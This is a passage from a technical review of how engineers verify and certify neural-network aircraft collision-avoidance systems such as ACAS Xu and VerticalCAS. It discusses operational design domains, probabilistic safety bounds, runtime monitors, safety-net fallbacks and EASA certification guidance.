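where $F_X(x)$ is the share of aircraft with a value of at most $x$, $F_Y(y)$ is the same for the second variable, and $F(x,y)$ is the share that meets both limits. The copula $C$ contains only the dependence. If altitude and speed were independent, one aircraft in 10,000 would be in the top 1% for both. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, about 13 in 10,000 would be. Other copulas that fit the bulk of the data equally well can give quite different figures for such extremes, where there are few records to choose between them. A Gaussian copula also gives no combination of ranks a probability of exactly zero, so it can show that a combination is rare but never that it is impossible.

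### Encounter models

Aviation researchers have detailed statistical models of close encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) covers situations that may occur after the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed. Researchers built such models from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States, according to a 2025 review by Katz and colleagues.

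These models often consist of two Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another and with what probabilities. One network generates the starting state of an encounter, and the other generates the changes at each time step. Correlated models generate both flight paths together, because an air traffic controller may be directing both aircraft. Uncorrelated models, which are for aircraft flying by sight, generate each path separately. When there is too little data on a new aircraft type, modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

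A model that omits a dependence can make a system look safer than it is. Londner and Moss point out in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the pilot models in use treated all encounters alike. Simulations with these models can underestimate the collision risk in encounters where pilots are less likely to respond.

### A region built from 622,110 states

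Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive an ODD automatically from recorded states. Each recorded state gets an "affinity" that equals 1 at the state itself and falls off like a bell curve:

$$\alpha_i(x) = e^{-d_i^2/2}, \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from $x$ to recorded state $i$, measured in widths of the bell, and the affinity $\alpha(x)$ combines all the bells. A point belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The affinity is 0.14 at a point two widths from a single recorded state and 0.35 at a point two widths from each of three. Isolated states get narrower bells, so the ODD includes less space around a rare state than around a common one.

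To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues hold back some records and choose the share of real states that the ODD may wrongly exclude. If they hold back 99 records and allow 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among those records. A new state from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the ODD. This is the main statistical guarantee, but it does not limit how many impossible states the ODD includes.

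For a formal proof, the guarantee is weak:

- The excluded states are those with the lowest affinity, which tend to be the rare ones.
- An encounter passes through dozens of states, so far more than 10% of encounters could enter the excluded area at some point.
- Reducing the permitted share to one in a million takes at least 999,999 held-back records.
- The method picks the held-back records at random, so many of them probably have close neighbours from the same flight. A new flight has no such neighbours.

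Christensen and colleagues tested the method on 622,110 VerticalCAS states and 385,925 HorizontalCAS states from earlier experiments. They compared each result with the "known" ODD, which in both cases is an input box. More than 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside the box. With the permitted share at 10%, the method accepted 59% of the VerticalCAS test points in the box and 46% of the HorizontalCAS ones. These figures don't measure how well the method separates possible states from impossible ones, because the box contains both.

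The 59% also overstates how much of the box the method covers, because half of the test points were slightly shifted copies of recorded states. By a rough calculation from the published shares, these copies make up about 63% of the VerticalCAS test points in the box, and the method accepted 63% of the points in the box at its most lenient threshold. The derived ODD therefore probably covers very little away from the recorded states.

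Another test supports the criticism of convex hulls. Christensen and colleagues removed all VerticalCAS states with an altitude difference of at most 300 ft and at most eight seconds left, then checked whether each method left this gap empty. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points in the gap, compared with 4.2% for the new method. When the researchers also marked the removed states as outside the ODD, the figure fell to 0.55%.

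In a proof, however, leaving such a gap empty could be dangerous. One in ten recorded states was in the gap, which includes the last seconds before a possible NMAC. If a set of recorded flights contained no states there, the method would exclude most of the gap.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, and that it excludes valid conditions missing from the data. They present it as one piece of evidence to use alongside expert knowledge. The HorizontalCAS version also treats −180° and 180° as far apart, although they are the same direction. The same kind of jump between angles probably caused one of Bak and Tran's NMACs.

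### The data manifold

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues that a specification should cover only the inputs that a network will actually encounter in operation, which it calls the "data manifold". These are usually a small part of the input space. The data manifold rarely has an exact mathematical definition, so engineers usually approximate it with a small region around each training input. A training set can contain hundreds of millions of inputs, far too many to write into a VNN-LIB query. The specification languages CAISAR and Vehicle let the engineer refer to a data file instead, but someone still has to decide whether the data represent real operation.

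The approximation does not work for ACAS Xu, because the designers trained the networks on grid points spread across the whole input box. Small regions around these points would largely recreate the box.

The paper also argues there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that never arise in normal operation. This is hard to accept for collision avoidance, which has to work when normal operation has already failed.

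Simple physical limits can't exclude unrealistic inputs to networks that process camera images, because almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) addresses this problem for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The researchers trained a second network, the generator, to produce runway images from the aircraft's state and a few numbers that represent other visual variation. They then joined the two networks, so the verifier varied only the generator's few inputs instead of every pixel. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states.

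To make verification possible, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 × 16 and replaced the original image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof covers only images that this smaller network can produce. The researchers also measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. This check can reveal training images that the generator fails to reproduce, but not weather or obstacles missing from the training images.

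### What absence from the data can show

Suppose a type of encounter does not appear among $n$ independent recorded encounters. If its probability is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% only when $p$ is greater than about $3/n$, so the data can rule out only probabilities above that.

In simulations of the compressed ACAS Xu networks, NMACs occurred in 1.5 of every 10,000 encounters. To show that an unrecorded type of encounter is at most a tenth as common as that, an engineer would need 200,000 independent encounters without it. States from successive seconds of one flight do not count as independent. Even if each unrecorded type is rare, together they may not be rare.

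Collisions are much rarer. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, jet airliners currently have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and they fly more than 75 million hours each year. At that rate, nine months of worldwide jet traffic would contain 0.09 collisions on average. Before a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025, no jet airliner anywhere had been in a mid-air collision for nine years, so data from those years would have contained no examples of one.

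Radar records contain near misses, but the records come from airspace where controllers and TCAS already prevent most conflicts. A situation may be missing from the data only because these protections worked. If an engineer excludes it from the verification of a new avoidance system, nobody checks whether the new system would prevent it too.

### Weighting inputs instead of deleting them

An alternative is to keep every state and attach a probability to what happens in it. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, did this for VerticalCAS. They began with cells and verifier results, as in the earlier reachability proofs, but assigned probabilities to the aircraft's movements:

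- After a climb or descent advisory, the ownship accelerates as advised with a probability of 50%, harder than that with 30%, and in the wrong direction with 20%.
- The intruder accelerates upwards at an eighth of g, downwards at an eighth of g, or not at all, each with a probability of one third.

A calculation backwards from the NMAC cells gives an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC from every other cell $c$:

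$$\Pr(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} \Pr(c')$$

$A_c$ contains the advisories possible in the cell, $p_i$ is the probability of movement $i$, and $C_i$ contains the cells that this movement can lead to. The two maxima take the worst case over the possible advisories and over the cells each movement can reach. For a simple example, suppose only one advisory is possible, and movements with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% lead at worst to cells with bounds of 0.01, 0 and 0.2. The bound for the current cell is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.045.

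Large cells make this bound useless. In a simplified version where the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s, the bound for encounters starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation was 1. Splitting the cells where the result was most uncertain lowered the bound to 0.027 but increased the number of cells from 340,000 to 12 million.

The calculation for the full system took about ten days and proved that the probability of an NMAC is below 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight with 40 seconds left, and below 0.0605 for any starting state at that time. The second figure, about one in 17, is a bound for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending steeply, so it is not an accident rate. To estimate the risk across real traffic, an engineer would have to weight each starting state by its frequency, which an encounter model can supply.

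The bound allows for a pilot who sometimes accelerates the wrong way, a possibility that would probably make a yes-or-no proof fail. But it still excludes some behaviour, because any acceleration not on the list has a probability of zero. The model also draws a new acceleration every second, independently of the last. To enter a climb of about 1,900 ft/min as fast as the model allows, an intruder needs eight upward accelerations in a row, which has a probability of one in 6,561. Real pilots who start a climb usually continue it, so the model may give such manoeuvres far too low a probability.

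In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead assign probabilities to the inputs of a single decision. Their program divides the input space into boxes, and a verifier classifies each box as safe, unsafe or undecided. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.92 and the unsafe ones 0.03, the probability of a safe output lies between 0.92 and 0.97. The program then splits the most probable undecided box, using sample points to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

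Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on a version of property φ₂. The table shows three of them. The first number in each name stands for the previous advisory and the second for τ.

| Network | Probability of a safe output | Probability of an unsafe output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.5% to 100% | 0% to 1.5% | 47 s |
| 3-1 | 92.3% to 97.2% | 2.8% to 7.7% | 190 s |
| 4-7 | 91.3% to 97.9% | 2.1% to 8.7% | 382 s |

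The ranges were narrower than those from ProbStar, an earlier program, on all nine networks. These ranges are weak evidence about safety in flight, because Li and colleagues assumed a Gaussian distribution for the inputs instead of taking one from air traffic. They also describe the property as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, whereas the standard φ₂ only forbids it from being the worst.

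### Where to spend the effort

Spending equal effort on every improbable cell would be wasteful. In the 2021 study, Katz and colleagues object that ordinary reachability analysis labels a system unsafe even if the only path to an NMAC is extremely unlikely. Engineers might then redesign the system around that path and cause more nuisance alerts in normal traffic.

This is a good reason to check likely dangers first, but it doesn't require deleting the rest. The program by Li and colleagues starts with the most probable undecided box, and any boxes still undecided at the end widen the range it reports. Deleting those boxes would have the same effect as assuming they are safe.

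Simulation studies also concentrate on dangerous encounters while accounting for how rare they are. If the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, ordinary random simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate it. Importance sampling generates dangerous encounters more often and then reduces their weight, so if a type of encounter appears 1,000 times too often, each case counts for a thousandth. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents a method that searches for the most likely failures, using two-aircraft encounters initialized from Lincoln Laboratory's model.

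Probability alone is still a poor guide, because a rare state in which a wrong decision causes a collision can matter more than a common harmless one. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) trained intruder-detection networks with more data generated for states where a detection error carries a high risk. In simulated encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC without avoidance, this reduced NMACs by 33% compared with ordinary training.

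## What happens if an excluded situation occurs in flight?

A network returns an advisory for every input, including inputs that engineers left out of the proof. An advisory for an excluded input may still be right, but it looks the same as one that the proof covers. Unless another part of the system checks whether each input is in the region covered by the proof, the pilot cannot know when the guarantee no longer applies.

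### How inputs end up outside the region

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| sensor error | the tracking software overestimates an intruder's climb rate |
| false or faked track | someone broadcasts the position of an aircraft that does not exist |
| intruder manoeuvres harder than assumed | an intruder in level flight suddenly dives |
| pilot does not follow the advisory | the system advises a climb and the ownship descends |
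| unplanned type of aircraft | an air taxi stops and hovers |
| mistake in the constraint | a formula expects an angle at the starting point, but the software measures it from the ownship's nose |

Many aircraft broadcast their own position. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, a collision-avoidance system must check such a broadcast before using it, by interrogating the intruder's transponder. The time until the reply arrives gives an independent measurement of distance, which should expose a crude fake. Someone who also fakes the replies might still deceive the system.

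The review also mentions the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of their conflicting TCAS advisory. If a crew descends while the system is advising a climb, the network receives a combination of previous advisory and vertical rate that an engineer may have excluded as impossible.

A proof can fail to apply even when every input stays inside the verified region. For example, a proof that assumes the intruder flies straight no longer covers the encounter once the intruder starts to turn, even though its distance, direction and speed are ordinary at each moment.

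### A climb rate just over the limit

Measurement error can put an ordinary flight outside the range kept for verification. Suppose no aircraft in the airspace climbs or descends faster than 3,200 ft/min, the limit Stefani and colleagues used, and an engineer verifies the network for exactly this range. An intruder is climbing at 3,100 ft/min. Its transponder reports altitude in steps of 100 ft, so each second the reported altitude either stays the same or jumps by 100 ft. Taken literally, these readings mean climb rates of 0 and 6,000 ft/min. The tracking software smooths the jumps, but an error of up to 300 ft/min may remain, so the network may receive a rate of 3,400 ft/min.

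The proof has to cover every input the network can receive in operation, so the engineer should widen the range by 300 ft/min at each end, to ±3,500 ft/min. This raises the number of 200 ft/min bins from 32 to 35. If both aircraft need the margin, the number of combinations rises by 20%.

Relations between inputs also need margins for measurement error. For a level intruder at τ = 10 s, the altitude limit was 633 ft. If the measured altitude difference can be wrong by 50 ft and τ by one second, the limit becomes 737 ft.

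Sensor error also changes which advisories count as safe. With ten seconds left, a climb at 1,500 ft/min from level flight was safe if a level intruder was less than 111 ft above. With an altitude error of up to 50 ft, the measured difference has to be less than 61 ft. The proof in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) requires the controller to choose actions that are safe for every true state within the sensor error of the measurement. With larger errors, verification therefore has to cover more inputs, and fewer advisories are acceptable.

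To handle uncertainty, ACAS X's tracking software supplies several possible states with weights, and the system averages the table's scores over them before choosing an advisory. A network that replaces the table has to run on each of these states, and some may be outside the region even when the most likely one is inside.

### Checking the assumptions every second

Some runtime checks take only a comparison or two, such as whether a climb rate is within its range or whether $d_v \le d_i$. Checking an assumption about motion takes at least two successive measurements. Mitsch and Platzer use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to derive such checks from the safety proof. A check passes if, under the proof's laws of motion, some true state close enough to the first measurement could have led to a state close enough to the second.

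Comparing only consecutive measurements can miss slow drift. Suppose the proof assumes that the intruder keeps a constant speed, and the sensor is accurate to within 20 ft/s. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 40 ft/s, so readings of 500, 530 and 560 ft/s all pass. But the speed must have changed, because it was between 480 and 520 ft/s at the first reading and between 540 and 580 ft/s at the third. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a running estimate that keeps only the values compatible with all readings so far. In this example, the estimate is 510 to 520 ft/s after the second reading, and no speed in that range is compatible with the third.

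They assume that sensor errors never exceed the known bound. A faked track that moves like a real aircraft would pass every check of this kind. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a check also needs access to the right data. The HorizontalCAS networks, for example, take only the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading as inputs, so one set of inputs does not show whether the intruder is flying at the speed the proof assumed.

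The check also has to fail early enough for someone to act before the aircraft are too close, so it has to test a stricter condition that implies safety. If the network chooses a bad advisory, the system can replace it before the pilot receives it. An intruder's manoeuvre is harder to handle because the sensors can detect it only after it has begun. Mitsch and Platzer's recovery guarantee would require the fallback to start as soon as the deviation begins.

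A monitor cannot directly observe whether some assumptions hold, so it can only estimate their probability. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine these estimates into a single estimate for the whole proof. If a proof needs two independent assumptions, with estimated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined estimate is their product, 0.72. The method predicted safety violations in simulations of a small car and an underwater vehicle, but its error bounds depend on well-calibrated estimates. Ruchkin and colleagues also warn against unrealistically strict assumptions. If a proof allows no measurement noise, for example, the monitor will raise the alarm almost constantly.

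### Four ways to respond, and how each can fail

**Clamping the input.** The software can replace an input outside the region with the nearest value inside it, but the network then gives advice for a different encounter. Suppose the region includes descent rates only up to 3,200 ft/min, and an intruder 600 ft above a level ownship is descending at 4,500 ft/min, with ten seconds until the aircraft are closest. The intruder will pass 150 ft below, so the ownship should stay level. After clamping, the intruder appears to be on course to pass 67 ft above, and a well-designed network would probably advise a descent. If the ownship descends at 1,500 ft/min, it ends up 211 ft lower and 61 ft from the intruder. Later decisions might correct the mistake as the intruder's altitude drops faster than the clamped rate implies, but the proof does not cover them.

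The stored table can supply an advisory for states that the engineer excluded from the network's proof, if the table's grid includes them. The VerticalCAS table ends at 6,000 ft/min, so it has no entry for an aircraft climbing faster. A stored table also doesn't protect against false measurements, because it receives the same wrong input as the network.

**Handing over to a simpler controller.** The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes switching from the network to a controller that offers more assurance but performs less well. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, presents a possible fallback. It selects from a set of manoeuvre sequences and keeps the system safe indefinitely, provided its model's assumptions hold. But the event that invalidated the network's proof may also invalidate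 the fallback's. In Mitsch and Platzer's flight example, the ownship either flies straight or circles, and the conditions for both manoeuvres assume that the intruder flies straight. If the check fails because the intruder is turning, neither manoeuvre has a guarantee. The fallback therefore needs a proof with broader assumptions, and the system has to switch while the fallback can still avoid the intruder.

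**Alerting the pilot.** TCAS withholds its advisory if it is very uncertain about an intruder's track. Without a separate warning, a pilot could mistake the missing advisory for "clear of conflict". A traffic alert at least prompts the pilot to look for the intruder, but aircraft closing at 1,200 ft/s cover two nautical miles in ten seconds. The pilot may also be unable to see the intruder because they are in cloud, or on the ground if the ownship is unmanned.

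Another kind of protection corrects the network's output. Prebet and colleagues describe a monitor that replaces any action the safety proof does not permit. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports a method that enforces the relevant standard properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Such methods can block a bad advisory only where a rule applies and its assumptions hold, so they do not solve the problem of an intruder that behaves in a way the model excludes.

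### Safety nets

A safety net stores table entries only for states where the network is known to be wrong. Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, built one for an open-source version of ACAS X. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reported a systematic test on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The method has four steps:

1. Train the networks on every grid point of the table.
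2. Run them on every grid point and compare their advisories with the table's.
3. Store the inputs and the correct advisory wherever the two differ.
4. In flight, round each input to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the stored list, use the stored advisory; otherwise, run the network.

The combined system therefore gives the table's advisory at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network makes the list longer.

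| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per decision on an ordinary processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

(1 MiB is about 1.05 MB.)

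The guarantee does not cover inputs between grid points. The VerticalCAS grid points are 25 ft apart near the ownship's altitude but 1,000 ft apart at 3,000 to 8,000 ft from it, so the software would treat an intruder 3,490 ft above as one 3,000 ft above. The scores in the original tables are interpolated between grid points, so the resulting advisory can differ from the one at the nearest point.

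A safety net also does not handle inputs outside the grid. Simple range checks can detect these inputs, but the study leaves the response to the aircraft's other systems.

The earlier hybrid proposal for ACAS Xu, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, did cover inputs between grid points. According to the 2026 study, it divided the state space into boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box were consistent with the table's. The safety net stored the table entries for boxes that did not pass. The check covered only τ = 0 and one speed per aircraft, a total of 304,000 boxes. The networks took up 122 to 218 MB and the stored entries less than 0.2 MB, whereas in VerticalCAS the stored list accounts for 99.4% of the total size. The 2026 study attributes the difference to larger networks and coarser boxes. The narrow range of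 situations in the earlier test is probably another reason.

### Does the fallback defeat the purpose of compression?

The 2026 study compares the safety nets for both systems with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu. The HorizontalCAS safety net is almost three orders of magnitude smaller, and the VerticalCAS one is slightly more than one order smaller. But HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS have smaller tables of their own, which take about 41 MiB and 1.2 GiB respectively, calculated from the published grids at four bytes per score. The safety nets are therefore only about nine and six times smaller than the tables they replace.

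They are also larger than a plain list of advisories. The safety nets in the study return an advisory without its scores, and a list of the table's advisories in grid order would do the same. At one byte per state, this list would take 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS. It would need no network and would give the same guarantee at every grid point. Much of the safety net's size comes from its storage format, which uses about 280 bytes for each VerticalCAS exception. A compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS total to 20 MiB by the study's estimate, but the plain list could also shrink to 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to encode nine advisories.

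For ACAS Xu itself, Boniol and colleagues put the networks and safety net at 65 MB or more for each of the five tables. A full table takes 944 MB, or about 94 MB if it stores one value per state instead of all the scores. They conclude that the safety net "largely offsets" the benefit of the smaller networks. The networks and safety nets for all five tables would need at least 325 MB, which fits into the 512 MB of a recent flight management computer but not into the 120 MB available on older hardware. Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams need less than 3 MB per table.

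Adding table entries for every state excluded from verification would make the fallback even larger. If an engineer excluded 60% of the states, the fallback would have to contain 60% of the table. It would be better to compare the network with the table on those states too and store only the errors. Running VerticalCAS on all 36.5 million grid points takes less than half an hour at 46 µs per state, so excluding some of them saves almost no computing time. Excluding them could shorten the list of stored errors, but if one of the excluded states occurred, any wrong advisory from the network would go uncorrected.

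Leaving out the scores also has a drawback, because ACAS X needs them for interpolation, uncertain measurements and encounters with several intruders. A safety net could not simply store the scores wherever the network gets them wrong. A network reproduces scores only approximately, so almost every grid point would count as an error and the stored list would be as large as the table.

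## What must certification evidence show about excluded inputs?

Even with a fallback in place, the system's developer has to convince an aviation authority that leaving inputs out of the proof was justified. The authority approves the whole system, so a proof about the network is only part of the evidence.

| Evidence | What a proof over a restricted region adds | What the company still has to show about excluded inputs |
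|---|---|---|
| requirements | proof that the network meets a requirement throughout the region | which requirements still apply outside it |
| documented ODD | a region that reviewers can compare with the ODD | that every real situation is inside the region or harmless |
| training data | counterexamples to add to the data | whether the network had any training there |
| proofs about the network | coverage of inputs between data points | a separate reason for each exclusion |
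| closed-loop analysis | limits on which advisories are possible in each cell | that flights cannot get there, or what happens if they do |
| encounter simulation | areas that need fewer samples | how often simulated encounters go there |
| checks of the deployed code | properties that must survive conversion to aircraft software | that the runtime check works |
| flight tests | test points near the edge of the region | whether recorded inputs stayed inside |

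If the operational design domain (ODD) wrongly omits a situation, the training data, test data and proof will probably omit it too, because engineers derive all three from the ODD. Encounter simulation can reveal the mistake, but only if the encounters come from a model of real traffic and nobody filters them by the same ODD. For example, suppose the ODD stops at a descent rate of 3,200 ft/min and the traffic model produces an intruder descending at 4,500 ft/min. That encounter is evidence that the limit is wrong, and the evidence is lost if an engineer deletes the encounter as invalid.

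Flight tests are independent of the ODD in the same way, but they include too few encounters to find rare faults. The network that Liu and colleagues analysed had already flown when the verifier found its faults.

### What European guidance asks for

Conventional certification proceeds from requirements to code, but a neural network's behaviour also depends on its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training, the trained network and the software that runs on the aircraft. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers networks that do not change after approval, in systems that assist a human (Level 1) or share tasks with one (Level 2).

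A network that recommends a climb to a pilot, who then flies it, would be Level 1. An unmanned aircraft that manoeuvres with little or no human supervision would be Level 3. The 2024 paper does not cover Level 3 or reinforcement learning, the method used to train the network that Liu and colleagues analysed.

EASA uses "operational domain" (OD) for the operating conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the machine-learning component alone. Other industries use "ODD" for the whole system. If the ODD is narrower than the OD, another part of the system has to handle the conditions outside the ODD. The ODD may occasionally be wider than the OD, because training slightly beyond the operating range can improve performance.

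Both descriptions may let the range of one input depend on the value of another, so an altitude limit that grows with τ is acceptable in principle. Experts have to review the ranges and the relations between them. Any requirement that first emerges during development, as an exclusion often does, also has to go to the team that assesses the safety of the whole system.

Two of the objectives concern the data. Completeness means that the data cover the whole ODD. One suggested check is to divide the input space into small boxes and count the data points in each, as in the VerticalCAS coverage study. Representativeness means that the data follow the right distribution. These aims conflict for collision avoidance because data that match real traffic contain hardly any near misses, while data spread equally across the boxes contain far too many. A company could use one test set to show coverage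 and another to estimate performance in real traffic.

Completeness also depends on how the company counts combinations. At the end of the process, EASA asks for an evaluation of the network that covers all pairs of ODD parameters. If "pairs" means pairs of bins, the coverage study would need only 6,000 well-chosen data points (100 altitude bins times 60 time bins), about 3% of its 192,000 combinations. This test could easily miss a fault that appears only at a particular combination of altitude, vertical rate and time.

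The test data must also share no points with the training data. A network trained on every grid point of a table, as in the safety net study, therefore needs test points between the grid points. Comparing the network with the table at every grid point is still valuable, but it isn't an independent test because the network was trained on those points.

### Why statistics cannot replace a proof

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how far the error rate in operation can differ from the one measured in development. One standard bound is

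$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training samples, $d$ measures how complex a function the network can represent, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong.

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 parameters. If we take this as a rough value for $d$ and set $\delta$ = 5%, the bound is 60 percentage points for 100,000 samples and 10 points for 10 million. Even 10 points is hundreds of times the NMAC rate of the compressed networks in simulation, so the bound is useless here. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. They also concern the average over all inputs, so even a tight bound would not rule out a fault in a rare situation.

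A formal proof covers every input in its region, however rare. For small networks, formal verification can cover a whole input grid. The verifier results that Julian and Kochenderfer used in 2019 covered every cell of their VerticalCAS grid. EASA calls formal methods promising for testing robustness, but it is too cautious about small networks when it describes these methods as apparently limited to local evaluations, meaning small areas around chosen inputs.

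EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods together in a 2023 project called ForMuLA, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical component. One property of interest was stability, meaning that a small change in the inputs should not change the estimate much. Local stability checks cover the whole input box only if their areas leave no gaps. With five inputs and areas that each span a tenth of every input's range, full coverage takes at least 100,000 checks.

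A company needs some evidence about inputs it leaves out of the operational design domain (ODD), even when its proof omits them. EASA asks for robustness tests that include inputs outside the expected distribution, and for requirements on detecting such inputs in operation.

### How one research team derived an ODD

EASA does not prescribe a method for writing an ODD. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose one with five steps:

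1. Describe who uses the system, for what, and in which scenarios.
2. List the operating conditions of the whole system in a table. This is the OD.
3. Divide the system into functions and decide which of them use machine learning.
4. Derive an ODD for each machine-learning component from the OD.
5. Choose the component's inputs and architecture.

The team, at the German Aerospace Center, applied this to PyCASX, which combines versions of VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. For the vertical component, they dropped conditions that do not affect its task, such as latitude, and replaced the two aircraft's altitudes with the difference between them. The OD allows each aircraft to climb or descend at up to 5,000 ft/min, so the difference can change by up to 10,000 ft in the longest permitted time of 60 seconds. They used this as the limit on relative altitude.

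The method's strength is that a reviewer can trace each limit back to an earlier decision. However, as Werner and colleagues acknowledge, its table format cannot make one range depend on another, although EASA allows such relations. The 10,000 ft limit on altitude difference therefore applies even ten seconds before the aircraft pass, when the difference can change by only another 1,667 ft. By a simple area calculation, about half of the altitude–time combinations in this ODD could not lead to an NMAC as the aircraft pass, whatever the advisory. To exclude them from a proof, an engineer would have to document the relation between altitude difference and time separately.

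The ODD also goes beyond the original VerticalCAS table, which ends at 8,000 ft and 40 seconds. If the networks were trained only on that table, they would have no training data for 47% of the altitude–time rectangle. The developers have to either shrink the ODD or extend the table.

In other respects the ODD is too narrow. It permits only a pilot reaction time of zero, in line with earlier research, and assumes that GPS has no error. Taken literally, a reaction time of zero puts every human pilot outside the ODD. This matters for safety because pilot delays alone made Julian and Kochenderfer's first VerticalCAS proof fail.

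Werner and colleagues compare their result with an operational design domain (ODD) for ACAS Xu from MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning. They criticise the MLEAP version, which has only six ranges, for omitting aircraft type and turning ability, among other things. Its distance range also begins at 499 ft, so it excludes two aircraft that are 400 ft apart horizontally and 20 seconds from losing vertical separation, even though a turn could still prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

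Missing or incorrect units can also cause errors. The MLEAP ranges have no units, and Werner and colleagues give the speeds in feet per minute, which would make the upper limit of 1,200 about 12 knots. The ACAS Xu networks use feet per second, so the limit is actually 711 knots.

Christensen and colleagues' method derives an ODD from recorded data. Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD derived this way, and worked only from requirements. Data could still help check the result, for example by revealing real flights outside the proposed limits.

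### Rules and standards still in preparation

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. The notice responds to the European Union's AI Act and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for comments.

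In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, and comments closed on August 12. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which could bring both the network that Liu and colleagues analysed and automatic avoidance on unmanned aircraft within the guidance. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA still described both documents as proposals. It suggested that authorities ask, among other things, what a system should not be used for and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones.

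The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for certifying machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published that year. Existing standards, such as DO-178 for software, still apply to the conventional parts of the system, but they don't cover how to assure a function learned from training data.

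In the United States, the FAA favours an incremental approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, relying on existing certification processes and industry standards. The roadmap gives principles but no detailed requirements for input ranges. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A fixed VerticalCAS network would count as learned AI, so a proof completed before approval would still apply to the network in service.

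Retraining the network would require re-examining much of the certification evidence, because retraining can change the network's advice anywhere in the input box. Katz and colleagues point out that even small changes to the rules of TCAS need extensive analysis before approval.

### Does the proof apply to the software that flies?

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but aircraft computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the precision and on the order of the steps. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting before adding gives the correct answer, 1. Double precision also gives 1, but it has the same problem with larger numbers.

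Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be right about a network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong about the same network when it is deployed. Many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but only to make sure that their bounds contain the exact result. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the aircraft will still run the network in less precise arithmetic. Parallel hardware makes the problem harder, since it may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounded result.

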